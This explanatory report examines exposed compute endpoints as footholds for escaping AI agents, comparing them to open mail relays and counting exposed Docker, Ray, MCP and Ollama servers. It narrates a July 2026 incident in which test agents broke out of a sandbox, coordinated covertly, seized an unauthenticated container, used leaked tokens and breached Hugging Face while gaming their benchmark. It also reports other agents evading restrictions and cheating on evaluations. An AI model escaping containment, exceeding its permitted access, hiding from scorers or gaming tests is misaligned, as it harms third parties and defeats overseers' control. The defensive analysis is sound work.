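# Closing exposed compute endpoints that escaping AI agents could use

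## Open relays, open proxies and exposed compute

An exposed endpoint is a network address where anyone on the internet can run code or a model without logging in. Usually the owner did not set up a login, but sometimes the owner wanted strangers to use the machine. An escaping AI agent, one that acts outside the environment its operator meant to confine it to, can use an exposed endpoint as a base. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models did this while breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

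Email had a comparable problem in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Spammers sent their mail through open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages even when neither the sender nor the recipient is one of their users. Later they turned to open proxies, which pass on anyone's network traffic and make it appear to come from the proxy. Blocklists, safer default settings, scanning and pressure on owners made both much scarcer. Whether the same measures could reduce the number of exposed compute endpoints depends on how closely those endpoints resemble relays or proxies.

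### How a mail server relays a message

A mail program on someone's computer does almost no routing. *Open Relays and Mail Sinks* (Word to the Wise, 2012) explains that the program hands every message to the same server, which works out where to send it. That server connects to the recipient's mail server, or to another server on the way there, using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. It sends its own name, then the sender's address, the recipient's address and the message. By answering with a success code, the receiving server takes responsibility for delivery. If the recipient's mailbox is on that server, the job ends there. If the mailbox is somewhere else, the server connects to another server and passes the message on, which is called relaying.

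Very little in the exchange proves who the caller is. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999), a set of guidelines for makers of mail software, assesses how far a server can trust each thing it learns from a caller. Anyone can forge the machine's stated name and the sender's address. The recipient's address is at least the intended one, and the caller's numerical network address is usually genuine. Lindberg's rule for a closed relay therefore relies on the recipient and on where the connection comes from. The server accepts a message if the recipient belongs to one of its own domains or if the calling machine has permission to send through it, and it refuses all other messages, which an open relay would accept.

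Early mail servers were open relays on purpose. When Jonathan Postel wrote the definition of SMTP in 1982, the internet joined so few military sites, universities and corporate laboratories that the participants could recognise one another, according to Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP*. Connections were slow and often failed. Carnegie Mellon's *Open Mail Relay Security Guidelines* explain that if a machine on the route to a site was down, a relay could send the message by another route and keep it from bouncing. Safari Books Online's *Open Relays* adds that administrators found open relays convenient for their own users. According to Word to the Wise, it was also good manners to let people nearby send mail through your server.

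Abuse of open relays was rare until about 1997. According to *The return of the open relays* (2013), by the blocklist publisher Spamhaus, a company named Cyber Promotions began sending advertisements on a massive scale from its own servers that year. Administrators around the world blocked its addresses. Cyber Promotions then used other companies' mail servers to deliver the advertisements, sending many thousands through each one. It changed servers constantly so that nobody could block the route in advance.

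Mail sent through an open relay arrived from an address that recipients had no reason to refuse. A spammer on a slow line could send the relay a single copy with a long list of recipients, and the relay would send out the rest. Recipients could not block the relay without losing the legitimate mail of the company that owned it, which was one of Lindberg's arguments for closing relays at the source. Lindberg also thought it extremely difficult to get damages when the sender and recipients were in the United States and the relay was in Sweden. Spamhaus describes relay owners whose internet connections were so full of junk that they could neither send nor receive their own mail.

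### Proxies

A proxy forwards network traffic in general, much as a relay forwards mail. A computer sends its request to the proxy, which contacts the destination and returns the response. The destination sees the proxy's address, not the computer's. Organisations run proxies for their staff to filter web traffic or to keep copies of frequently requested pages.

Such a private proxy can become usable by anyone through fairly small oversights. A program that accepts network connections does so on a port, a number that tells the machine which program an incoming connection is for; mail servers, for example, use port 25. If a proxy accepts connections on an address that the whole internet can reach, and no firewall blocks them, anyone can connect to its port. Authentication should then stop strangers by requiring a password, a token or some other proof of who is making the request. A list of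 permitted network addresses can do a similar job. A proxy with neither is open. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once gave owners a checklist that also shows how proxies become open. It covers whether the proxy allows connections from untrusted networks, whether it has proper access controls and the latest patches, and whether anybody regularly checks for unauthorised use.

An open proxy hid the source of spam just as an open relay did, but it is a more general tool because it can carry web requests and attempted break-ins as well as email.

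### Exposed endpoints

An exposed compute endpoint runs a stranger's instructions, whereas open relays and proxies only forward traffic. Ordinary companies and universities have several reasons to own machines that could become exposed endpoints.

Docker is a popular system for running containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need and isolated from the rest of the machine. A background program starts and stops containers on request, and by default it accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. To manage containers from elsewhere, an owner can make it listen on a network address too, by convention on port 2376 with encryption and port 2375 without. According to Docker's documentation, remote users may gain root access, which is full control of the machine, unless the owner secures this connection. A stranger who finds the interface open to the internet without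 a password could therefore use the machine to run their own programs.

Notebook servers are a second example. An analyst types code into a web page, the server runs it and shows the result underneath, and a whole research group may share one server. Jupyter, the project behind a widely used notebook server, says in its documentation that access to the server means access to running arbitrary code. A new server therefore requires a long random token, or a password if the owner prefers one, and by default every user who logs in can do everything. The owner can remove the login by setting both the token and the password to empty strings, but Jupyter advises against this unless some other layer controls access. Jupyter's *Public Notebooks and Security* (2017) told people not to disable authentication, when many were already running notebook servers that the public could reach.

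Some web services are built to compile and run other people's source code, which programming courses and security benchmarks, among others, may need. A careful owner runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. The endpoint in the July 2026 incident was a service of this kind and belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. According to Modal, the customer had designed it to compile and execute code from anyone on the internet, without authentication, in a Modal sandbox. Modal also says that its sandboxes are not open to unauthenticated traffic unless a customer chooses to allow it.

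A sandbox protects the machine it runs on and that machine's other customers. It may not protect the rest of the internet, because code inside it may still have egress, the ability to send traffic out. A visitor can use a sandbox with egress as a proxy, even if its owner built it for something else. Modal's isolation held in July, but OpenAI lists several ways its agent used the customer's container as an outbound relay.

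### Mistakes, choices and exposed credentials

A machine is open by mistake when its owner did not intend the public to have access. One example is a container interface meant to be reachable only from the office. I think most administrators would also include a notebook whose owner blanked the password to save time, because the owner chose that setting without meaning to let strangers in. Such mistakes can be hard to see from inside. Spamhaus found in 2013 that most new open relays came from two devices that worked badly together. A firewall or filtering appliance accepted mail from the internet and passed it to the company's mail server. The mail server was usually configured correctly, but because the mail came from an internal address, the server treated it as a colleague's and relayed it to any destination. In most cases the company learned of the open relay only after a spammer had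 found it.

Other machines are open by design. Their owners know that strangers use them and want them to, as the administrators of early relays did and as Modal's customer did. These owners learn nothing from a letter saying that their machines are open. Unless they change their minds, the remaining question is how much a stranger should be able to do there. To limit this, Modal's advice after the incident included letting an application reach only the outside addresses it needs.

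An exposed credential is a password, key or token left where anyone can read it, for instance in a public dataset. Unlike an open endpoint, the machine or account requires a login, but strangers can find what they need to get in. For example, a Jupyter server prints a web address containing its token when it starts, and a user who pastes that address into a public forum publishes the token too. A scan for missing passwords will not flag the server, because it still requires a login. A safer default would not have helped either, because the server already required a token by default. Spamhaus similarly found that some apparent open mail relays were closed servers whose passwords spammers had guessed or stolen. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials as well as the open endpoint.

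### What a foothold supplies

A foothold is a machine or account belonging to someone else from which an intruder can keep acting. The least it can supply is a network address, which makes traffic seem to originate at the foothold, so blocks on the intruder's own address stop working. Open relays and open proxies supplied little more than that. A foothold may also let the intruder run code on an ordinary server processor, or store tools and collected data. Some footholds supply only storage. In July, OpenAI's agents used an exposed credential to enter an account on a file-hosting service and kept material there. A few footholds supply graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips on which large models run.

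Whether an escaping agent needs a relay, a proxy or compute depends on where its model runs. Anthropic's engineering account *Scaling Managed Agents* divides an agent into a "brain" and "hands". The brain is the model and its harness, the program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions it requests. The hands are the sandboxes and tools where those actions take place. Anthropic at first kept everything in one container, then moved the harness out, partly because the whole session was lost if the container failed. The harness now sends the container a name and an input and receives a string in return. If the container fails, the harness can start another.

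Anthropic built this arrangement for customers, and it involved no escaping agent, but an escaping agent could use a distant endpoint in the same way. The model, running on its developer's GPUs, produces a command, and the harness runs that command in the sandbox where the agent is supposed to stay. The command sends code to the exposed endpoint, which runs it and returns the result for the model to process. Because the model never moves, even a cheap machine without a GPU can give the agent what it needs from the endpoint, which is an address, code execution and storage.

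It does remain tied to its developer. OpenAI's models were still running on OpenAI's own systems in July, and the company could halt the agents by halting the evaluation runs. (Halting an agent does not by itself remove programs that it has left running on other people's machines.)

A copy of a model running elsewhere has no such tie, but it needs far more. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that training produces; deploying them on new computers; acquiring the money or compute to run further copies; and keeping that compute while evading human control. An ordinary exposed endpoint lacks the necessary hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which freely downloadable models copied themselves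 between machines. A model with 27 billion weights ran on one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 122 billion ran on two H100s, newer GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 27 billion weights fill 54 gigabytes, and the model needs more memory to process text. The Claude and GPT models in the same experiments could not copy themselves because their developers offer them only as a remote service, so they copied the weights of a downloadable model instead.

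Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that the resources needed to store and run a current large model would make its covert spread easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. This is Hintze's judgement, not a measured result. It seems right for the largest models but less certain for one that fits on a single GPU, since one busy GPU in a big company's cluster is easy to miss. An exposed endpoint that already runs a model may not give an escaped model somewhere to run, because an outsider who can only send prompts gets answers from the installed model and cannot upload other weights.

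Closing ordinary endpoints would therefore mostly affect agents whose models still run on their developers' servers, while escaped copies would depend on machines with GPUs. Supporters of the campaign to close open relays saw its limits from the start. Lindberg wrote that even if 99% of mail servers refused to relay for strangers, spammers would find the remaining 1% or connect directly to every recipient at higher cost. Lindberg still thought the campaign worthwhile because it would force spammers to operate openly. But spammers needed many relays, and needed other servers to accept the mail those relays sent. An escaping agent may need only one endpoint, and its code can run there even if other servers reject its traffic.

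## How OpenAI's agents used an open endpoint in July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to write a working attack on software with a known vulnerability. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

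Much of what is known about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

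### Out of the sandbox

The sandboxes got their software packages from Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies. Artifactory could reach the internet even though the sandboxes could not. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch an address it chose could therefore use it as a proxy, and agents had been doing so since 26 May. In late June they took administrator control of it, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through another flaw that Artifactory's maker did not know about.

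Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the vulnerability that the task specifies. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach. There they noticed traces of other agents doing the same.

On the evening of 8 July one agent began leaving messages there as the names of new directories, and others found them and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had used this improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Only one agent had to find a way into an outside machine, because the others could read on the board how it was done.

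### The container on Modal

According to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, agents used the board at 03:32 UTC on 9 July to share a complete method for taking over the Modal customer's application, which let anyone run code without logging in. The application was named after CyberGym, an older benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

OpenAI's report dates the agents' first code execution to 08:30 that morning. By 11:34 they could run commands as root, but only one per submission. At 20:16 two agents had an interactive root shell, which let them run any command and use its result in the next one. Hugging Face, working from logs it recovered from the container, dates the first root command to 04:01, more than seven hours earlier than OpenAI does. The companies have not reconciled these times, but by either one the agents controlled the container about two days before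 they got into Hugging Face.

The agents needed two weaknesses to get a root shell: the missing login, which let them submit programs, and a flaw in the application that let them go from submitting programs to controlling the shell. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, named both in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Fixing only the application flaw would still have let strangers run programs on the machine, because the application was built to run them.

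According to OpenAI's event table, the agents shared a CyberGym API key (a password for programs) along with the method, although an endpoint without a login should not need one. Perhaps the application checked the key for only some requests. If so, extending the check to every request would not have kept these agents out, because they already had the key.

The agents already had internet access before they had the container, but Wijk and colleagues describe the container as a more convenient route and quote OpenAI's explanation. Artifactory could make only limited kinds of request, while the container could run whole scripts, send any type of web request with credentials attached, and return the results. The container also had a different address, which was useful because some agents had found that Hugging Face rejected them as bots when their requests came from an OpenAI server. At times,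 OpenAI's sandboxes could not reach Hugging Face directly.

OpenAI lists four ways in which the agents used the container as an outbound relay:

- They sent queries to other companies' services with credentials that had already leaked. A leaked key is worth little to an agent that cannot send a request with the key in it, and from the container it could.
- They forwarded requests through short-lived tunnels, which are temporary connections that carry traffic on to somewhere else.
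- They sent results back through public paste sites, where anyone can post text, and through webhooks, which are web addresses that accept data from programs.
- They published results in public Hugging Face repositories and shared data and working techniques with other agents.

An open proxy could have carried the traffic for the first two, but it could not have run the scripts that produced that traffic. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face calls the container the "control, staging, and egress base" for the whole campaign.

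### Into Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face on 9 July, when the agent that had started the message board noticed that the site hosted a dataset of another model's recorded attempts at CyberGym. The agents could not open it because the owner approved readers one by one. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next morning, another agent found 14 working access tokens with upload permission in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them.

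Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's processing server return private files when it opened the dataset. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 16:07 that day, an agent had used a second flaw in the dataset processing to run a command on one of the servers. The agents then installed a small script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Over the next day and a half, they ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

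The agents kept using the container on Modal throughout. On 12 July an agent working inside it downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's Hugging Face account. That night agents used a stolen key to install Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN) in the container. This made a stranger's container part of Hugging Face's internal network, and through it the agents copied source code that outside addresses could not reach. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and contacted Modal, which closed off the container.

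The usual figure for the size of the attack is about 17,600 actions, in roughly 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them mainly from logs that the agents had left on the container. The figure includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so it is a minimum. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, had already reported more than 17,000 recorded events, when the company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

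Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, give a somewhat different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they held these flags back because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and got a perfect score without leaving the sandbox.

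This account's authors acknowledge that it is weakened by their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search and summarise far more material than they could read. They caught the model making errors. The order of events is more certain, because the accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face broadly match each other and the transcripts.

### Who ran the application

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's timeline, as corrected on 30 July, attributes the application to an unknown third party, who had labelled it CyberGym. A day before the correction, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported, from an unnamed source, that the agent had reached infrastructure tied to the CyberGym project, which made the endpoint seem to belong to the benchmark's makers. The application also had an endpoint that the published CyberGym software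 does not provide, so whoever deployed it had changed or added something. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test.

Jingxuan He, one of the university researchers behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg that he did not know whose application it was. He added that whoever set it up had not done so securely, because they left it accessible to anyone on the internet (Claims Journal, 2026). Modal described it more neutrally, as an application designed for strangers' code. The owner has not spoken publicly, so it is unclear whether they meant to serve strangers or had put up a research tool for a few colleagues without thinking about who else could find it. The second would be an ordinary mistake, which a message to the owner might have corrected.

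In both cases the customer had to choose open access, so Modal's default settings were not at fault. Modal later advised that anything facing the internet should require a login, accept connections only from a list of permitted addresses, and treat all code from users as untrusted. A customer who wants to offer a public service cannot follow the first two recommendations.

Press coverage also confused the endpoint with a separate set of break-ins. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had found publicly exposed credentials and used them on other services, including four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. The models used one account as an outbound relay and staging path and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source who named Modal as one of the four services. A summary by IMDA, the Singapore government's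 media and technology authority, also counts the Modal customer among the four. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports both that the agents used exposed login credentials to get into the four accounts and that the Modal endpoint had no login.

Both can hardly be true of the same machine. The roles do match. OpenAI's later technical report describes the Modal container as a relay, and an account at a storage company, called Organization 1, as the place where agents kept their data. But the report introduces the container separately from the accounts that agents opened with leaked credentials, and states that it required no authentication. Most likely the July statement did count the Modal application, and "exposed credentials" was a loose description of how the agents got in. The API key on the message board may be why the statement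 used that phrase.

### If the endpoint had been closed

Even if the customer had required a proper login with a key that had not leaked, the agents would still have had plenty they could use.

The agents already had internet access through Artifactory before they used the container. From 08:46 on 9 July, sixteen minutes after OpenAI's first record of code running on Modal, they were also using Artifactory to send requests through public web services, including one for testing web requests and another for taking screenshots of web pages. By combining these two, an agent could make a page fetch information from elsewhere, then read that information from a screenshot. Agents retrieved cloud storage credentials from Hugging Face's systems this way. The method was slow and awkward, but it required no account on either service and no break-in. On 12 July, an agent also used Artifactory to download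 a 731-megabyte file that another agent had fetched through the Modal container a few hours earlier, so the agents could have done that step without the container.

On the evening of 9 July, an agent found credentials for an account at Organization 1 in a public archive of pasted text. Within an hour, agents were storing material in the account, but they could not run anything there.

The agents also had the Hugging Face tokens. Other OpenAI agents had already used such a token in May, during an unrelated training run. Those agents had internet access, found six exposed tokens, and used one to set up a small proxy on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts users' applications. They deployed the proxy at 20:49 on 26 May and had a response from it four minutes later. By 21:08 they had used it to deploy another under a second account. They had therefore built for themselves part of what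 the Modal container later provided ready-made.

The May case is imperfect evidence of what the July agents could have done without the Modal container, because the May agents could send web requests through a different OpenAI system that allowed more than the rebuilt Artifactory did. In July, agents used the container to test Hugging Face tokens and send requests with credentials attached. Without it, they would have needed another way to use the tokens before they could build anything with them. They already controlled the container when they first stored files at Organization 1, so that success does not prove they could have managed without it either.

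Closing the endpoint would probably have slowed the agents down without keeping them out, because the attack itself did not depend on a computer outside Hugging Face. Its first stage required an upload to Hugging Face and a request to a public address. Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, they had far better machines than the container. Only the VPN step clearly required a computer elsewhere that could join the network, and by then the agents had been inside for more than a day.

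A delay might still have mattered, because the agents were short of time. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a little over nine hours after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers, a large share of them stopped at once, including all of the attack's leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think that some outside process killed them. If the agents had needed one more day to find a usable base, the coordinators would have stopped before that first command ran. Other agents would have carried on, as they did on 12 and 13 July, though probably with less earlier work to use.

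The argument that delaying the agents would have helped is weaker if it relies on OpenAI noticing them. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the run could continue. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. With that system running, any extra time the agents spent looking for a base would have given people more time to stop them.

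Closing the endpoint would have left investigators with less evidence. Many agents worked through a single container, so their logs collected there and Hugging Face could read them. Agents scattered across screenshot services and paste sites would have left fewer records.

### How the agents got in

The incident involved several systems besides the endpoint, and the agents entered them in different ways.

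| What the agents used | How they got in | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory, at OpenAI | Software flaws | Internet access |
| Application on Modal | No login, then a flaw in the application | Code execution, a new address, a relay |
| Account at Organization 1 | Leaked credential | Storage |
| Hugging Face user accounts | Leaked tokens | Permission to upload |
| Hugging Face's servers | Software flaws, then stolen credentials | Code execution, private data |
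| Screenshot, paste and request-testing services | Open to the public | Go-betweens |

The agents got in once through an unauthenticated machine that ran code. They used leaked credentials to get into Organization 1 and the Hugging Face user accounts, and OpenAI's July statement mentions two more accounts that the agents only read from. They exploited software flaws to get into Artifactory and Hugging Face's servers, and to turn limited access on Modal into full control. OpenAI describes no case in which they relied on a guessed or weak password. The public web services are a separate case because they were working as intended and their owners had nothing to repair.

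One incident is a poor basis for estimating proportions. Dubach likewise notes that it doesn't give a base rate for how often agents will escape, because it happened in an unusual test with reduced safeguards. Other disclosures show that agents overstep in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Axios reports the institute's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time.

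Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Such a site has to accept messages from strangers, because requiring a login would deter witnesses.

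## What is exposed today and who uses it

The application on Modal was one customer's project. Anyone who scans the internet will find many other machines that take instructions from strangers. Some run any program they receive. Others run only the tools their owner has listed, and a few of those tools run commands. Many just answer prompts with a language model, which is little help to an agent looking for somewhere to run code. Published totals for exposed AI systems often combine all three kinds.

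### Machines that run any code

A single request to an open Docker interface can start a container with access to all the files on the host, according to ELLIO's *What Gets Deployed via Exposed Docker APIs*. ELLIO, a security company, collects such requests with honeypots, decoy machines that record what intruders do.

Scans have found only about 500 exposed Docker interfaces at a time. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans for insecure machines, asked for the Docker version on port 2375 and counted the machines that answered. Its *Accessible Docker Service Report* (2022) gives a total of 551 on 4 July 2022. Of these, 290 ran software built before February 2019, which suggests that nobody was maintaining them. Kaspersky's *Dero miner zombies biting through Docker APIs to build a cryptojacking horde* (2025) gives 520 for April 2025, taken from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected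 devices. It also gives a monthly average of 485 for that year, with the most in China (138) and Germany (97). Shadowserver and Shodan scan differently, but the total seems to have changed little in three years.

A few hundred machines would still be plenty for an agent that needs one. The agent would be competing with other scanners, since ELLIO sees more than 1,000 addresses a day looking for open Docker interfaces, about twice Kaspersky's figure for the interfaces themselves. Some of those interfaces may also be honeypots, since ELLIO alone describes attacks on hundreds of its own.

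Good recent counts are hard to find for Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines, and for Jupyter notebook servers. A locked server of either kind often answers a scanner with a login page or a refusal, so the number of reachable servers is a poor guide to how many would run a stranger's code. Kaspersky describes attacks throughout 2023 and 2024 on Kubernetes clusters that accepted anonymous requests. Tech Jacks Solutions lists Kubernetes, Docker, Ray and the database Redis among the services that a group known as TeamPCP took over in December 2025.

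Ray spreads a large computation, such as training a model, across many machines. Its dashboard accepts commands and runs them on the cluster without requiring a login. Ray's maintainers consider this acceptable because they intend Ray for closely controlled networks, but public vulnerability databases list it as a flaw. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when their company, Oligo Security, first studied the problem in 2024. Elsewhere the report gives the number as "over 200,000", citing Shodan, and a caption calls the growth tenfold, although a rise from a few thousand to either number would be more than that. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, and they confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

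### Servers that offer tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to find and use outside tools. A client connects to an MCP server and requests a list of its tools, which comes with instructions for calling each one. This would suit an escaping agent, because one general client works with every server and the agent wouldn't need to know a server's tools in advance.

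Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 MCP servers through Shodan in mid-2025. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without a login. In December of that year, SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported that the company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorisation. The largest figure is in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026). Censys, which scans the whole internet continuously, found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses by 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. It had started looking on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed.

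Only a small share of the servers would let a stranger run commands. Censys sorted the servers by tool name and put 687 in a group for system control, which covers running commands, opening a shell and managing processes. About 90 had a plainly named tool such as "run_command". One server, apparently on a personal laptop, offered a full command shell and access to the clipboard. Censys did not call any of the tools, so it counted servers that advertise control of a machine without confirming that they allow it.

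The cloud security company Wiz called tools on exposed MCP servers and reported the results in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*. About 70% of exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. Code execution was among the rarest problems, though Wiz gives no figure for it. Some tools were themselves AI agents with access to a command shell, so what a caller could do depended on what they could persuade the model to do. One such agent refused to show its cloud credentials, then revealed them when Wiz reworded the request as a check of the machine's assigned role.

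An escaping agent can also use tools that don't run code. Censys counted 172 MCP services that retrieve web pages and 18 that control a browser. If such a server fetches any address a caller names, it works much like an open proxy. OpenAI's agents got data out of a public screenshot service in a similar way in July.

OpenClaw is a self-hosted gateway that connects an AI agent to its owner's accounts, files and programs. A stranger who could give that agent instructions might be able to do anything the agent can. SecurityScorecard counted 135,000 OpenClaw instances in February 2026, and Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March. longform.social (2026), which compares the two counts, considers both sound and attributes the gap to differences in what each company measured. Neither count shows how many gateways would obey a stranger. If an owner closes OpenClaw's port, the instance drops out of the count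 even if other ways into the machine stay open. In one case from Malaysia, for example, a network storage device ran OpenClaw alongside a remote desktop service and a VPN.

### Servers that answer prompts

Ollama is a popular program for running downloadable models on one's own hardware. It has no login of its own, so anyone who can reach it can send prompts and leave the owner to pay for the electricity. Its interface also has commands for downloading and deleting models. With these, an outsider may be able to change which models the machine runs.

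SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found exposed Ollama servers at 175,108 different addresses over 293 days. The researchers saw 36% of these addresses only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced roughly three quarters of all sightings. Many summaries give the running total of 175,000 addresses as the number of exposed servers. Sysdig, another security company, repeats it as the number of "publicly exposed Ollama instances", which sounds like a count of servers open at one time. longform.social (2026) estimates from Shodan and Censys data that 25,000 to 30,000 servers were exposed on 11 May 2026.

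SentinelLABS also describes nearly half of the hosts as able to execute code, because 48% (about 84,000) advertised "tool-calling". That label usually means the model can write a request to use a tool, and the program that sent the prompt, not the host, carries it out. The finding is therefore weak evidence that these hosts would run a stranger's code.

vLLM does a similar job to Ollama, often in larger installations, and good counts of open vLLM servers are as scarce as those for Kubernetes. LiteLLM works differently. It passes prompts on to commercial providers using keys that its owner has stored in it, so an open LiteLLM server can give a stranger access to much stronger models than the machine could run itself.

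| Kind of server | What a stranger can do | Number | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Run any program, often with control of the host | 520 (April 2025) | Kaspersky, from Shodan |
| Ray | Run any program on the cluster | Over 230,000, with decoys (November 2025) | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| MCP | Call listed tools | 12,520, of which 687 advertise system control (April 2026) | Censys |
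| OpenClaw | Possibly direct the owner's agent | 63,070 (March 2026) | Censys, in longform.social |
| Ollama | Send prompts, possibly change the model | 25,000 to 30,000 (May 2026) | longform.social |

### Why the counts mislead

Honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract intruders, can greatly inflate a count of exposed hosts. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) initially counted 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. More than half were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts appeared to run 49 or more different services. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host had more than 26. Someone running a language model has no reason to put dozens of unrelated services on the same machine, but a decoy attracts more intruders that way. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

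SiliconANGLE (2024) described an older and far worse case. A report found more than 240,000 hosts in Shodan that looked like servers for Confluence, a program for company wikis, but only about 4,000 were genuine.

Nobody has published a similar correction for Ray's 230,000. About 115,000 of those servers would be real if decoys were as common as among the Ollama hosts, but fewer than 4,000, roughly Ray's 2024 count, if they were as common as among the Confluence hosts. Neither ratio necessarily applies to Ray, but the range is too wide to use 230,000 as an estimate of how many clusters an agent could take over.

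A real server may still not answer a stranger's prompts. Censys sent two harmless questions to its 10,600 remaining Ollama hosts, trying every model that each host listed, and about 1,500 hosts (7% of the original 21,100) answered at least one. Some of the others may have been slow or temporarily switched off, since SentinelLABS found that machines on home networks often hold models without running them. An agent that tried again later might get answers from more of them.

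Researchers can ask a model a question without doing much harm, but running a command on someone else's computer is an intrusion. Censys therefore did not use the MCP tools, and Wiz avoided any that could write or delete data. So the evidence on whether exposed machines are usable is weakest for those that would matter most to an escaping agent. Records of actual break-ins provide some of the missing evidence.

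Counting addresses is also a poor way to count machines. Of the hosts in SentinelLABS' total, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband, where a provider may change a computer's address. Over 293 days, one computer could be counted several times. Counting addresses can also miss machines. Censys found 177 MCP services behind a single address, which was probably a gateway that passed requests to many servers.

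The counts leave out other servers. The Docker figures cover only the default port, and more than a quarter of the Ollama instances in Censys' 2025 study were on a non-default port. Many cloud platforms put several customers behind one IP address and route requests by hostname, so a scanner that knows only the address cannot reach each customer's application. Of the MCP services Censys found, 38.5% were reachable only by hostname. Its Ollama study excluded instances with hostnames.

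The application that OpenAI's agents used on Modal would probably not have appeared in any of these totals. Scanners recognise Docker, Ray or Ollama by the way each product replies, and a customer's own code-running service has no standard reply to recognise. The counts are too high where honeypots are common and too low for custom services like that one, so I would not add the classes into a single total.

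### Whether the supply is growing

The best evidence of growth comes from one company's own measurements over time. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) counts more than 294,000 addresses that expose at least one of 43 AI tools, up about 60% in nine months from about 183,000 in October 2025. Exposure of LiteLLM nearly doubled, and exposure of Langflow, a tool for assembling AI applications on screen, grew by 169%. Several known flaws in Langflow let a stranger run code without logging in, so a Langflow server that its owner hasn't updated may belong with the machines that run anything.

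Honeypots may account for part of this increase, because the people who run them imitate the systems that intruders are currently targeting. In August 2026, Censys corrected other figures in the same preview after deciding that some of the industrial control systems it had counted were not real, and the AI totals may need a similar correction. Even so, honeypots alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise across so many products.

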